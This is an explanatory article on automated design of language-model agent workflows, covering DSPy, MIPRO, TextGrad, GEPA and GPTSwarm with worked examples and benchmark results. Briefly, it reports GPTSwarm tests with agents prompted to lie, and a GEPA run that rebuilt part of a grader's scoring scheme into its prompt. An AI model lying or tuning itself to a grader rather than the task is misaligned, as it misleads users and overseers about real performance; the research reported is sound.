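# Automated design and search of language-model agent workflows, 2024–2025

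## What an agent workflow is and what it means to search for one

Automated workflow design is a line of machine-learning research in which a program looks for a way to combine language-model calls to solve a task. The program proposes a combination, runs it on questions with known answers, and uses the score to decide what to propose next. People designed these combinations by hand until the first automated systems appeared in 2023, and many still do. Most of the influential systems followed in 2024 and 2025.

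A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A program calls the model by sending it a prompt (instructions plus any material the task requires) and gets a reply, usually over the internet from the company that runs the model. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a call by four settings: the model, the prompt, the output format and the temperature, which controls how random the reply is. A call has no memory of earlier calls, so if it depends on an earlier result, the program has to include that result in the prompt.

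That surrounding program is the workflow. It calls one or more language models in some order, with prompts, tools and rules for passing results on. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) describes, as an example, a coding assistant that retrieves the relevant files, proposes edits, runs the tests, and then uses a checking step to decide whether to revise or stop. Researchers often draw a workflow as a graph, with steps as nodes and the flow of results as edges. Loops and conditions ("if the tests fail, go back to the edits") are awkward to draw this way, which is why several methods store workflows as program code. A rollout is one run of a workflow on one question. Rollouts of the same workflow may differ in length, since a loop can end early on an easy question.

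Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) remarked in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* that the field had not agreed on a definition of "agent". Zhang and colleagues reserve "autonomous agent" for systems that choose their next step as they go. Most of the literature fits a looser definition, in which an agent is all or part of a workflow where a language model with its own instructions, and perhaps tools, carries out a task in several steps.

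### Patterns that people designed by hand

Most searches start from a handful of workflows that people invented in 2022 and 2023, and most papers also use these workflows as baselines.

The simplest is chain of thought, in which the prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer, for instance by including a few worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) show a model answering a question about a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only the answer, and 9, which is correct, when the example included the reasoning.

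Self-consistency runs the same prompt several times, at a temperature above zero, and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, Wang, Wei and colleagues raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems (*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, 2022). The right answer can win without a majority of the samples. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model is right only 30 percent of the time, but the right answer still wins the vote because the wrong answers are spread over many values.

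In self-refine, one model drafts an answer, criticizes it and revises it, repeating the loop until it finds no fault or reaches a limit on rounds. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports large gains on tasks such as writing dialogue but almost none on math, where GPT-4's score went from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The criticism was the weak step, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of math answers was that everything looked good.

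In debate, several copies of a model each answer alone, then read the others' answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds. With three copies and two rounds, Du, Li and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic expressions from 67.0 to 81.8 percent (*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, 2023).

In test-and-repair, which is used for code, the model writes a program and the workflow runs it on unit tests (inputs paired with the correct outputs). The results go back to the model, which tries again until the tests pass or the attempts run out. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports accuracy improvements of up to 12 percent on tasks that came with such tests. When a task has no tests, the model has to write its own, and a wrong test can send a correct program back for repair. *Revisit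 Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) examines the use of these self-written tests.

Later work has cast doubt on some of these. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate among five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a simple vote over their five initial answers. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single answer scored 72 percent, the best form of debate 74 and the vote 77. They also argue on theoretical grounds that if each copy updates its beliefs simply by counting the answers it sees, its expected confidence in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so debate adds nothing on average.

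Chain of thought, by contrast, is now often built into the model. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Even models that do accept them often reason anyway. The most accurate of the 36 models in that study gained only 2.7 points on competition math from chain of thought when compared with simply asking for the bare answer, because it kept writing out its working regardless. The gain was 16.0 points when the experimenters began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that prompts with worked examples now make reasoning models significantly worse. A single call in 2026 therefore often includes reasoning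 that had to be deliberately designed into a workflow in 2022, and a workflow that beat one call to an older model may not beat one call to a current model.

### The parts of an automated search

Hu and colleagues break any automated design method into a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function. The search space is the set of workflows the method can produce. If a method can only reword prompts, its search space excludes workflows with an extra call. The search algorithm decides which workflow to try next. The evaluation function gives each workflow a number, called the metric, which is usually accuracy on a benchmark but could also include cost, speed or safety.

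A candidate is one workflow that the search has proposed and scored. Many methods keep an archive of earlier candidates with their scores and derive new ones from it. Often a language model, known as the meta agent, proposes the candidates, and a second model, the executor, runs inside them. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as executor. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) likewise uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as meta agent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as executor. Using a cheaper model as executor saves money because the executor makes most of the calls. Testing thirty candidates on 128 questions takes 3,840 rollouts, each perhaps several calls long, whereas the meta agent may need only a hundred or so calls to write all thirty.

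Zhang and colleagues put the problem in one line. Given a task $T$, a search space $S$ and an evaluation function $G$, find

$$W^* = \arg\max_{W \in S} G(W, T),$$

that is, the workflow $W$ in $S$ with the highest score on $T$. In their notation each member of $S$ is a pair: a set of calls, each with its four settings, and a structure $E$ that connects them.

A real search tries a few dozen candidates from a practically endless space, so the best workflow it finds may be far from $W^*$. The formula also ignores cost unless $G$ includes it. Yue and colleagues include it by maximizing the expected value of $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is the quality of the result, $C$ is the cost of the run and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. If $\lambda$ is zero, a workflow of forty calls ranks above a single call even when it scores only a tenth of a point higher.

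The precedent for workflow search is neural architecture search, in which a program tries out layouts for a neural network (how many layers, of what kind, joined how) and keeps the ones that perform well. Hu and colleagues frame their problem in the same way and cite the success of searched networks in image recognition as a reason to expect searched workflows to outperform hand-made ones too. A new workflow is easier to score because it can run immediately on an existing model, whereas a new network layout normally has to be trained first.

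### Frozen models and held-out questions

That existing model is frozen, meaning that the search does not change its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The search varies only text or code outside the model, so it does not need gradients (the quantities that tell a training procedure which way to nudge each weight). It only needs to send prompts and read replies, which any paying customer can do. Hu and colleagues stress that their kind of search needs no specialized hardware. *BayesFlow* (2026) distinguishes these training-free methods from a newer family that does update weights, to teach a model to write better workflows.

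A search picks candidates by score, so it needs one set of questions, the validation set, to choose among them and a separate test set to measure the chosen one. Hu and colleagues used 128 validation and 800 test questions on most of their benchmarks, but 32 and 166 for graduate-level science and only 20 and 60 for the visual puzzles of the ARC challenge. They ran each candidate five times on the ARC puzzles, which averages out the model's randomness but not the effect of which 20 puzzles were drawn for validation.

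### A small example

A simple workflow might make three calls to one frozen model to answer each of twenty arithmetic questions like those Du and colleagues used, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 (the answer is 246). The first call answers the question. The second receives the question and the first answer, then answers again. The third receives the question and both answers, then gives the final answer. If this workflow gets 13 of the 20 right, or 65 percent, how a search can improve on the other seven depends on which parts of the workflow it is allowed to change.

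If the search may change only the prompts, the three calls and their order stay the same. A meta agent that receives the seven failed questions might find that the first call tends to add before it multiplies, and rewrite that call's prompt so that every product is written on its own line first. In DSPy, a programming framework for language-model pipelines, the user likewise fixes the steps, and an optimizer looks for the instructions and worked examples that score best. A prompt-only search can't show that the second call wastes money, because every workflow it can try includes that call.

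The search can instead keep the prompts fixed and switch the connections between calls on and off. There are three possible links (first to second, first to third, second to third), which makes eight arrangements, and scoring all of them takes 8 × 20 × 3 = 480 calls. Cutting the link from the first call to the second makes the second an independent attempt, so an error in the first can no longer spread to it. Ten calls in a fixed order would have 45 possible links and about 35 trillion arrangements, which is too many to try. GPTSwarm, which treats a group of agents as a graph, uses reinforcement learning to decide which links to keep.

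Even the eight arrangements are enough to show why the test set matters. Suppose that none of them is really better than another and each has a 65 percent chance on any question. If their scores vary independently, the best of the eight will still get about 16 out of 20 on average. The search would report 80 percent, and fresh questions would bring the winner back to 65. (Real arrangements share the same questions and the same model, so their luck overlaps and the inflation is somewhat smaller.)

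A search over the whole code can reach many more workflows. It could make the three calls independent and add a majority vote. If the model has a 65 percent chance of getting each question right, the vote raises that to 72 percent. If instead there are thirteen questions it always gets right and seven it always gets wrong, the vote gains nothing. Running the workflow is the only way to find out whether the vote helps. The search could also keep only one call, have it translate the question into a Python expression, and let Python calculate the answer. That would probably score close to 20 out of 20 with a third of the calls, and neither of the narrower searches could have found it. Meta Agent Search and AFlow both search over code. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, a candidate is a single Python function that takes in the question and returns an answer, and the meta agent can write any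 code inside it.

None of these searches changes the program that alters the candidates. That program includes instructions, a rule for picking which earlier candidate to build on, and a way of showing results to the meta agent. Suppose that it shows the meta agent only the total, 13 out of 20, and that a change to it would also reveal the seven wrong answers. The change would not improve the current arithmetic workflow, but would lead to better proposals later. Evaluating it therefore takes a lot of computation, because the direct way to score a proposer is to let it run a whole search and score the results. Hu and colleagues call the search for a better meta agent higher-order design and left it for future work, pointing out that a meta agent is itself an agent and so could be searched for in the same way. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test that needs less computation. Its candidates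 are coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it scores them on ordinary programming tasks, on the assumption that an agent that programs better will also be better at rewriting itself.

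## Optimizing the prompts of a fixed pipeline: DSPy, MIPRO and GEPA

The narrowest kind of workflow search changes only the prompts. In the paper that introduced the DSPy framework, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) compared writing prompts by hand to setting a classifier's weights by hand.

### Signatures, modules and the compiler

In DSPy, a programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each model call in a signature, such as `question -> answer`. DSPy builds the instructions from the field names, so `english_document -> french_translation` produces a request for a translation. A module combines a signature with a way of calling the model. The simplest module, Predict, makes one call. ChainOfThought adds a field for reasoning before the answer, and ReAct lets the model use tools in a loop. Ordinary Python code connects the modules.

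Suppose a pipeline answers questions from an encyclopedia with two modules. The query module, `question -> search_query`, writes a search query, and a search tool returns one article. The answer module, `context, question -> answer`, reads the article and answers. There are three training questions:

1. What is the birth year of the author of *Frankenstein*? (1797)
2. What is the birthplace of the composer of *Carmen*? (Paris)
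3. In what year did Mary Shelley publish *Frankenstein*? (1818)

Suppose also that the query module always searches for the title of the work. The answer module then finds 1818 in the article on the novel, and it finds Seville, where the story takes place, in the article on the opera. Only the third answer is right.

DSPy's compiler takes a program, some training questions and a metric, and returns the same program with better prompts. Khattab and colleagues concentrated on adding worked examples. The difficulty is that training questions usually come with final answers only, and nobody has written down what a good search query looks like. Bootstrapping gets the missing examples from the pipeline's own runs:

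1. The compiler runs a "teacher" program, by default the unoptimized pipeline itself, on a training question, and records what goes into and comes out of each module.
2. It applies the metric to the final answer.
3. If the answer passes, the compiler saves each module's recorded input and output as a worked example for that module. If the answer fails, it throws the run away.
4. It goes on until it has enough examples, then inserts them into the modules' prompts.

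In the encyclopedia pipeline, only the third question passes. The query module therefore gets an example in which searching for the title was correct, which may reinforce the behavior that caused the other two failures. A run can also reach the right answer through a faulty step, and the compiler will save that step too unless the metric checks for it.

Some sets of examples work much better than others, so a second version of the compiler repeats the procedure, typically 10 to 20 times, changing the order of the questions and the number of examples each time. It scores each program on validation questions and keeps the best. The whole process took minutes to tens of minutes.

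The gains on 2023 models were large. On GSM8K math problems, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought scored 72.9 percent with bootstrapped examples, about the same as the 72.4 percent it reached with reasoning examples written by people. A program with no reasoning field went from 25.2 to 61.7 percent after two rounds of bootstrapping. The compiled prompts show that this program improved because its examples contained reasoning in the answer field, which was in effect chain of thought. Runs with such reasoning passed and became examples because the metric checked only the last number in that field.

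### One score, several prompts

Rewriting instructions as well as choosing examples makes the search harder, because the metric gives one score at the end and any of several prompts may have caused it. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, write the task as

$$\Phi^* = \arg\max_{V \mapsto S} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,x') \in D} \mu\big(\Phi_{V \mapsto S}(x),\, x'\big).$$

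Here $\Phi$ is the program, $V$ is the set of open slots in all its prompts, and $V \mapsto S$ fills each slot with a string. $D$ is the training set of questions $x$ with known answers $x'$, and $\mu$ is the metric, which scores only the program's final output and not the individual strings.

One approach is to change one prompt at a time and keep whatever raises the score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found this greedy search slower than the alternatives and no more effective. In the encyclopedia pipeline, a better answer prompt would probably leave the score at one out of three, because the article that reaches the answer module doesn't contain the birth year or the birthplace. The search would therefore discard the prompt, even though it would help as soon as the queries improved. Another approach gives a language model the earlier instructions with their scores and asks for better ones.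 With several modules, this means treating the whole program's score as if it were each prompt's score.

The MIPRO optimizer separates writing prompts from working out which ones improve the program's score. It first bootstraps several sets of worked examples for each module. A proposer model then writes several instructions per module, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some recorded runs. After that, MIPRO only chooses among combinations of these instructions and example sets. In each trial, it picks one of each for every module and scores the program on a small random batch of questions.

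A surrogate model guides the next pick by predicting how well a combination will score. MIPRO's surrogate, a lightweight statistical model called a tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into better and worse groups and favors choices that are more common in the better group. At regular intervals, MIPRO takes the combination with the best average score and tests it on the full training set. At the end, it returns the best of these fully tested combinations.

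With an old and a new instruction for each module, the encyclopedia pipeline has four combinations. If it answers one question correctly with both old prompts, one with only the new answer prompt, two with only the new query prompt and three with both new prompts, trying all four shows that the new answer prompt helps only alongside the new query prompt. Real searches have too many combinations to try them all. In its heaviest setting, a later version, MIPROv2, proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each module, which makes $18^4 = 104{,}976$ combinations for two modules.

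Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with the small open model Llama-3-8B, and it performed best on five. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two Wikipedia articles, most of the improvement came from the examples. Accuracy rose from 36.1 percent to at most 39.3 with better instructions alone, 45.8 with examples chosen by random search alone, and 46.4 with both. Instructions mattered more in a variant where the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. The score on that variant rose from 6 percent to 10.4 with examples, 14.6 with instructions and 23.3 with both.

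The surrogate can only choose among existing prompts, so if all 18 instructions for the query module share a mistake, MIPRO will find the best of them but won't correct the mistake.

### Written criticism passed backwards

Failed runs contain information about how to improve a prompt. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses this information by imitating backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks by working from the output back to the input to find how each weight contributed to the error. TextGrad does this with written criticism. One model criticizes the final answer. Then, for each call in reverse order, a model receives the call's input, its output and the criticism of that output, and explains how the input should change. When the criticism reaches a prompt, another call rewrites the prompt to address it. Each round adds at most one criticism call per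 link in the workflow.

For the *Carmen* question, the criticism of the answer "Seville" would be that the question asks about the composer. One step back, it would be that the article covers the opera and says too little about the composer's life. One step before that, it would be that the query should have named Georges Bizet.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to criticize and rewrite prompts for GPT-3.5, over 12 rounds of three questions each. Accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8 to 91.9 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for DSPy's bootstrapped examples. The two methods tied on GSM8K and a word-sorting task. However, all three tests had only one prompt to optimize, so they provide little evidence of how well criticism assigns credit between modules.

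Later work found that textual feedback works poorly in long pipelines. According to *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), the accumulated criticism can outgrow the model's context limit, and summarizing it makes it too vague to act on. Both problems can appear with as few as 10 to 20 steps. *TextResNet* (2026) sorts the feedback by component and has the optimizer ignore feedback that belongs to a different component. *AgentGrad* (2026) tests which agent is to blame instead of inferring it. It adds a hint to one agent's prompt, reruns the system, and selects that prompt for rewriting if the failure goes away.

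### GEPA: reflection, mutation and a Pareto set

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written feedback with an archive of candidates. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe that a rollout leaves a long written record (reasoning, tool calls, error messages), most of which is lost when the metric reduces it to a number. The user therefore supplies a feedback function that returns text along with the score. On HotpotQA, the text lists the relevant documents the pipeline has not yet found. On an instruction-following test, it lists the constraints the answer met and those it broke.

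GEPA divides the training data into feedback questions, which it uses to write prompts, and Pareto questions, which it uses to compare candidates. Each iteration has five steps:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the archive and one module within it. The modules take turns.
2. It runs the candidate on three feedback questions and records what happens.
3. A language model, the reflection model, receives the module's current prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback text. It works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt for that module.
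4. GEPA runs the changed program on the same three questions, and drops it if the score has not improved.
5. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new candidate on all the Pareto questions and adds it to the archive.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the Pareto questions.

To choose a candidate in step 1, GEPA first finds those with the highest score on each Pareto question. It removes any that another candidate dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. It then draws one of the rest at random, with a probability proportional to the number of questions on which it leads. A candidate with a poor average can therefore stay in use if it alone solves some question. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with always building on the best candidate, using the open model Qwen3-8B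 on four tasks. The average score rose by 12.4 points with the Pareto rule and by 6.1 with the simpler rule, because the simpler rule kept using rollouts on small changes to the same prompt.

The encyclopedia pipeline shows how the pieces fit together. For simplicity, the same three questions serve as both feedback and Pareto questions.

| Candidate | Author's birth year | Composer's birthplace | Publication year | Right |
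|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | wrong | wrong | right | 1 |
| New query prompt | right | right | wrong | 2 |
| New query and answer prompts | right | right | right | 3 |

The reflection model revises the query module's prompt first. The feedback on the first two questions is that the articles on Mary Shelley and Georges Bizet are missing. The reflection model finds that both queries named the work, and writes a new prompt instructing the module to search for the person who created the work, because articles about works seldom describe their creators' lives. The new prompt corrects the first two answers but makes the third wrong, because the query module now searches for Mary Shelley there too and the answer module picks the first year in her article, 1797. The candidate enters the archive because it answers two questions correctly, up from one.

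GEPA also keeps the original, because it is the only candidate that answers the third question correctly. GEPA picks the original next with probability 1/3 and the new candidate with probability 2/3. Suppose it picks the new candidate and it is the answer module's turn to be revised. The feedback gives 1818 as the right answer, and the article in the record contains that year, so the query was good enough and the mistake was in choosing among the dates. The reflection model writes an answer prompt that starts with finding the sentence about the event in question, and all three answers are then correct. If GEPA had picked the original, a new answer prompt would probably not have raised the score, and GEPA would have dropped that prompt after six rollouts.

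Real prompts grow much longer than this. On HotpotQA, the prompt for the second search began as one line asking for a query. GEPA's version fills most of a page and includes the advice that the first search usually covers only one entity. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

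GEPA also has an optional merge step, which takes two candidates that share an ancestor and have improved different modules, and combines their improved prompts in one program. Merging raised the average score by 1.1 points with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered it by 2.5 with Qwen3-8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, but *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) points out that they never tested this explanation.

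### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

The usual way to improve a model with a score is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at the same question and adjusts the model so that attempts scoring above the group's average become more likely. Their runs took 500 training steps of four questions with 12 attempts each, or 24,000 rollouts per task. These are the test scores in percent with Qwen3-8B:

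| Task | Start | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-article questions) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
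| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GEPA gained 9.6 points, GRPO 3.7 and MIPROv2 2.6. GRPO scored highest only on AIME, by the equivalent of fewer than two of the 30 questions. With GPT-4.1 mini, the comparison included only prompt optimizers, and the average gain was 12.2 points for GEPA, 6.1 for TextGrad and 5.6 for MIPROv2. Those GEPA runs cost $86 in total.

The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's full run took 3,593, about a seventh of GRPO's total, and the average over the six tasks is about a sixth. The comparison also puts GEPA at a disadvantage because its count includes the rollouts used to compare candidates, which make up most of its budget, while GRPO's count includes only training rollouts.

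GEPA's reflection model could also read which documents were missing, whereas GRPO received only the score. GRPO gained just one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, a result so small that it may reflect this training setup more than reinforcement learning in general. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, though training all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap. The results are good evidence that prompt search gets more out of a few thousand rollouts when informative feedback is available, but much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve with more tuning or a larger budget.

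### Results with current models

The models in these experiments were small or are now old, and had a lot of room for improvement. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of optimizer, including GEPA, on the newer reasoning model qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gain from any of them. The model already solved all 60 problems from two years of AIME. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 iterations without accepting a new prompt. Some of their other tests had only 20 held-out questions and could have missed modest gains.

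Yang and Li explain the result by arguing that a better prompt can fix mistakes about a task's format or requirements, but can't supply missing knowledge or make room for an answer that exceeds the output limit. The gains that others still find often fit this account. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on the math benchmark MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. The new prompt required the final answer alone, with exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches with the answer key. The gain is useful, but much of it comes from better agreement with the grader rather than better mathematics. The new prompt also cut the average output from 1,104 to 727 tokens.

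Yang and Li found one large gain from GEPA, with GPT-6 on a financial analysis task where it had produced no gain with qwen3.8-flash. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.89, although they give the gain as 0.14, which doesn't match those scores. GEPA had reconstructed part of the grader's scoring scheme from the feedback and included it as rules in the prompt. Yang and Li attribute about a quarter of the gain to this.

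*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimizers on eight models. GEPA had the highest median gain and improved the results of six models, but no optimizer was best for every model.

Using stronger models to propose prompts seems to help. *ROMA* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash propose prompts for GPT-4.1 mini, and beat ordinary GEPA by 2 to 6 points on three tasks. Stronger models may also make GEPA's procedure less necessary. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) replaced it with a simple tool-using agent that revises the prompt. With GPT-5 as the optimizer, the agent reached 93.1 percent on PUPA, against 91.1 percent for GEPA. The agent's score fell to 85.3 percent when the feedback was only the total score, without separate judgments of quality and privacy. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer, it reached 93.3 percent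 from the total score alone, apparently because the model worked out from the individual outputs what needed to change.

Optimized prompts do not always carry over to another model. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimized on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no reliable advantage on other models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with handwritten chain-of-thought prompts on both benchmarks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that edits that help on one benchmark often fail on another. Changing the model or the task will therefore probably require running the optimizer again. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of chat models changed once each had optimized prompts, so optimization can also affect which model to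 choose.

### What prompt search leaves fixed

Even a perfect prompt optimizer cannot change the structure that the programmer chose, which Yue and colleagues call a fixed scaffold. Suppose someone asks the encyclopedia pipeline whether the composer of *Carmen* was older than the composer of *Tosca*. The pipeline fetches one article per question, so no wording of either prompt will produce the answer unless that article gives both birth dates or the model remembers them. The pipeline needs a second search, which requires changing the code.

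DSPy is a partial exception to the fixed pipeline, because its compiler can run several optimized copies of a program in parallel and take a majority vote. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-3.5's chain-of-thought score from 72.9 to 81.6 percent. The gain came from adding calls after the search for better examples had finished. Broader searches such as MASS include prompt optimization as one stage and also change the pipeline's structure.

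## Optimizing the connections between agents: GPTSwarm and MaAS

The encyclopedia pipeline could not compare the composers of *Carmen* and *Tosca* because it had one search and one path from that search to the answer. Prompt optimizers do not change such paths. Other methods start from ready-made agents and search for the best way to connect them. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) learns one set of connections for a whole benchmark. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaAS, which assembles a different workflow for each question.

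### Agents as graphs

GPTSwarm represents an agent as a directed graph $G = (N, E, F, o)$. Each node in $N$ performs one operation, such as a model call or a web search. Each edge in $E$ passes one node's output to another node. $F$ contains a routine $f_n$ for each node $n$, and the output of node $o$ is the answer. Given a question $x$, node $n$ computes $f_n(z_n, x)$, where $z_n$ is all the output it has received from other nodes.

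The graph has to be acyclic, meaning that no path of edges leads back to its starting node. A program can then run each node after its predecessors, and the run always ends. However, a loop such as "revise until the tests pass" has to fit inside a single node or be replaced by a fixed number of rounds.

A swarm is a composite graph made of several agents and the edges between them. The search leaves each agent's internal edges fixed and selects only edges between nodes of different agents. A final node collects the answers, often just taking a majority vote. Suppose three agents each have two nodes, one that drafts an answer and one that checks it. Each of the six nodes could send its output to any of the four nodes in the other agents, which makes 24 possible edges.

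### A probability for each connection

With $d$ possible edges there are up to $2^d$ graphs, or about 17 million for these three small agents (somewhat fewer without the graphs that contain cycles). Nobody can score them all. There is also no gradient to follow, because an edge is either present or absent. Zhuge and colleagues get around this by giving each possible edge a probability $\theta_i$ and looking for the probabilities that produce the best graphs on average:

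$$\arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim D_\theta}\big[u_\tau(G')\big].$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the distribution over graphs that the probabilities define, and $u_\tau(G')$ is the score of graph $G'$ on task $\tau$. To draw a graph, the program goes through the possible edges in order, skips any that would create a cycle, and includes each remaining edge with its own probability.

The average score changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so it does have a gradient. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, estimates it from $M$ sampled graphs:

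$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{G \sim D_\theta}\big[u_\tau(G)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{u}_\tau(G_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i).$$

$\hat{u}_\tau(G_i)$ is the measured score of the $i$-th graph, and $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing it. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i)$ points in the direction that makes this graph more likely, and the score determines how far to move. The formula does not use derivatives of the language model, so the model can stay frozen.

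For a single edge with probability $\theta$, that factor is $1/\theta$ in a graph that has the edge and $-1/(1-\theta)$ in a graph that could have had it but does not. At $\theta = 0.5$ these are 2 and −2. Suppose the program samples four graphs. The two with the edge score 1 and 0, and the two without it both score 1. The estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot (-2) + 1 \cdot (-2)\big) = -0.5.$$

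With a learning rate of 0.1, the edge's probability moves from 0.5 to 0.45, and later samples include it slightly less often.

The edge may not be responsible for the difference in scores. The graph that scored 0 probably differed from the others in many edges, and it may have had a harder question. Every edge in a graph shares that graph's score, just as every prompt in a pipeline shares the pipeline's score, and only repeated sampling separates the useful edges from the rest. Chance alone can also move a probability. If all four graphs score 1 and three of them contain the edge, the estimate is $(3 \cdot 2 - 2)/4 = 1$, which pushes the edge's probability up although nothing suggests that the edge helps. Subtracting a typical score from each graph's score before the calculation reduces this noise. Subtracting 1 here would make the update zero. On their crossword task, Zhuge and colleagues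 subtracted a constant 0.4.

GPTSwarm's updates differ a little from the plain formula. On the MMLU benchmark, GPTSwarm adjusted each edge's log-odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1, and used Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the steps. With the same four graphs and learning rate, the first Adam step would move the edge's probability to about 0.475.

GPTSwarm can also optimize nodes by improving their prompts. It runs the graph on a question and records each node's input and output. An improvement procedure then revises each node's prompt using that record, the current prompt and a short description of the node's job, such as "a Python code generator". It updates each prompt as if the others were fixed. Zhuge and colleagues hypothesize that this is enough because each node has a separate purpose. That assumption is riskier when a better prompt helps only once another prompt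 has also improved, as in the encyclopedia pipeline.

### What GPTSwarm gained from its connections

The first experiment tested whether the search could disconnect harmful agents. Zhuge and colleagues combined equal numbers of truthful and adversarial agents on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The adversarial agents were prompted to answer with a lie. All agents used GPT-4-Turbo, and a majority vote decided the final answer. Swarms ranged from one agent of each kind to seven of each. Three of each gave 36 possible edges, and so up to 69 billion graphs. The search ran for 200 iterations, each testing four graphs on one question per graph, for only 800 graph runs in total.

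That restored the score to the level of a single truthful agent but no higher. The truthful agents all had the same prompt, so a vote among them could add little. The result shows that REINFORCE can find a strong signal in a very large space with few samples. However, an agent that lies on purpose is an unusually strong signal, and most real choices between connections make much less difference.

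In a comparison with three agents of each kind, GPTSwarm answered 83.0 percent of 153 questions correctly, and ordinary debate answered 57.5 percent. DyLAN, an earlier method that rates the agents and removes the worst, answered one more question correctly than GPTSwarm, for a score of 83.7 percent. Its optimization cost $105.93, compared with $5.32 for GPTSwarm.

To beat the baseline, Zhuge and colleagues gave seven truthful agents different roles from a list including botanist, sommelier and cybersecurity expert. The optimized swarm beat the single agent by 2.1 ± 1.1 points over five training runs. They don't report a score for the same seven agents using an ordinary vote, so the gain could come from the roles or the extra calls as well as from the learned connections.

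The crossword experiment has a better control. It connected three agents, one based on chain of thought, one on Reflexion (which revises an answer in response to criticism) and one on tree of thoughts (which explores several partial solutions). Each edge started with a probability of 10 percent, and the search ran for ten steps with GPT-3.5, using 20 graphs per step. The share of correct words rose from 46.5 to 57.5 percent. Because the optimized graphs also had more edges, about 33 on average, and so required more computation, Zhuge and colleagues tested random graphs with the same average number of edges. These scored 51.0 percent.

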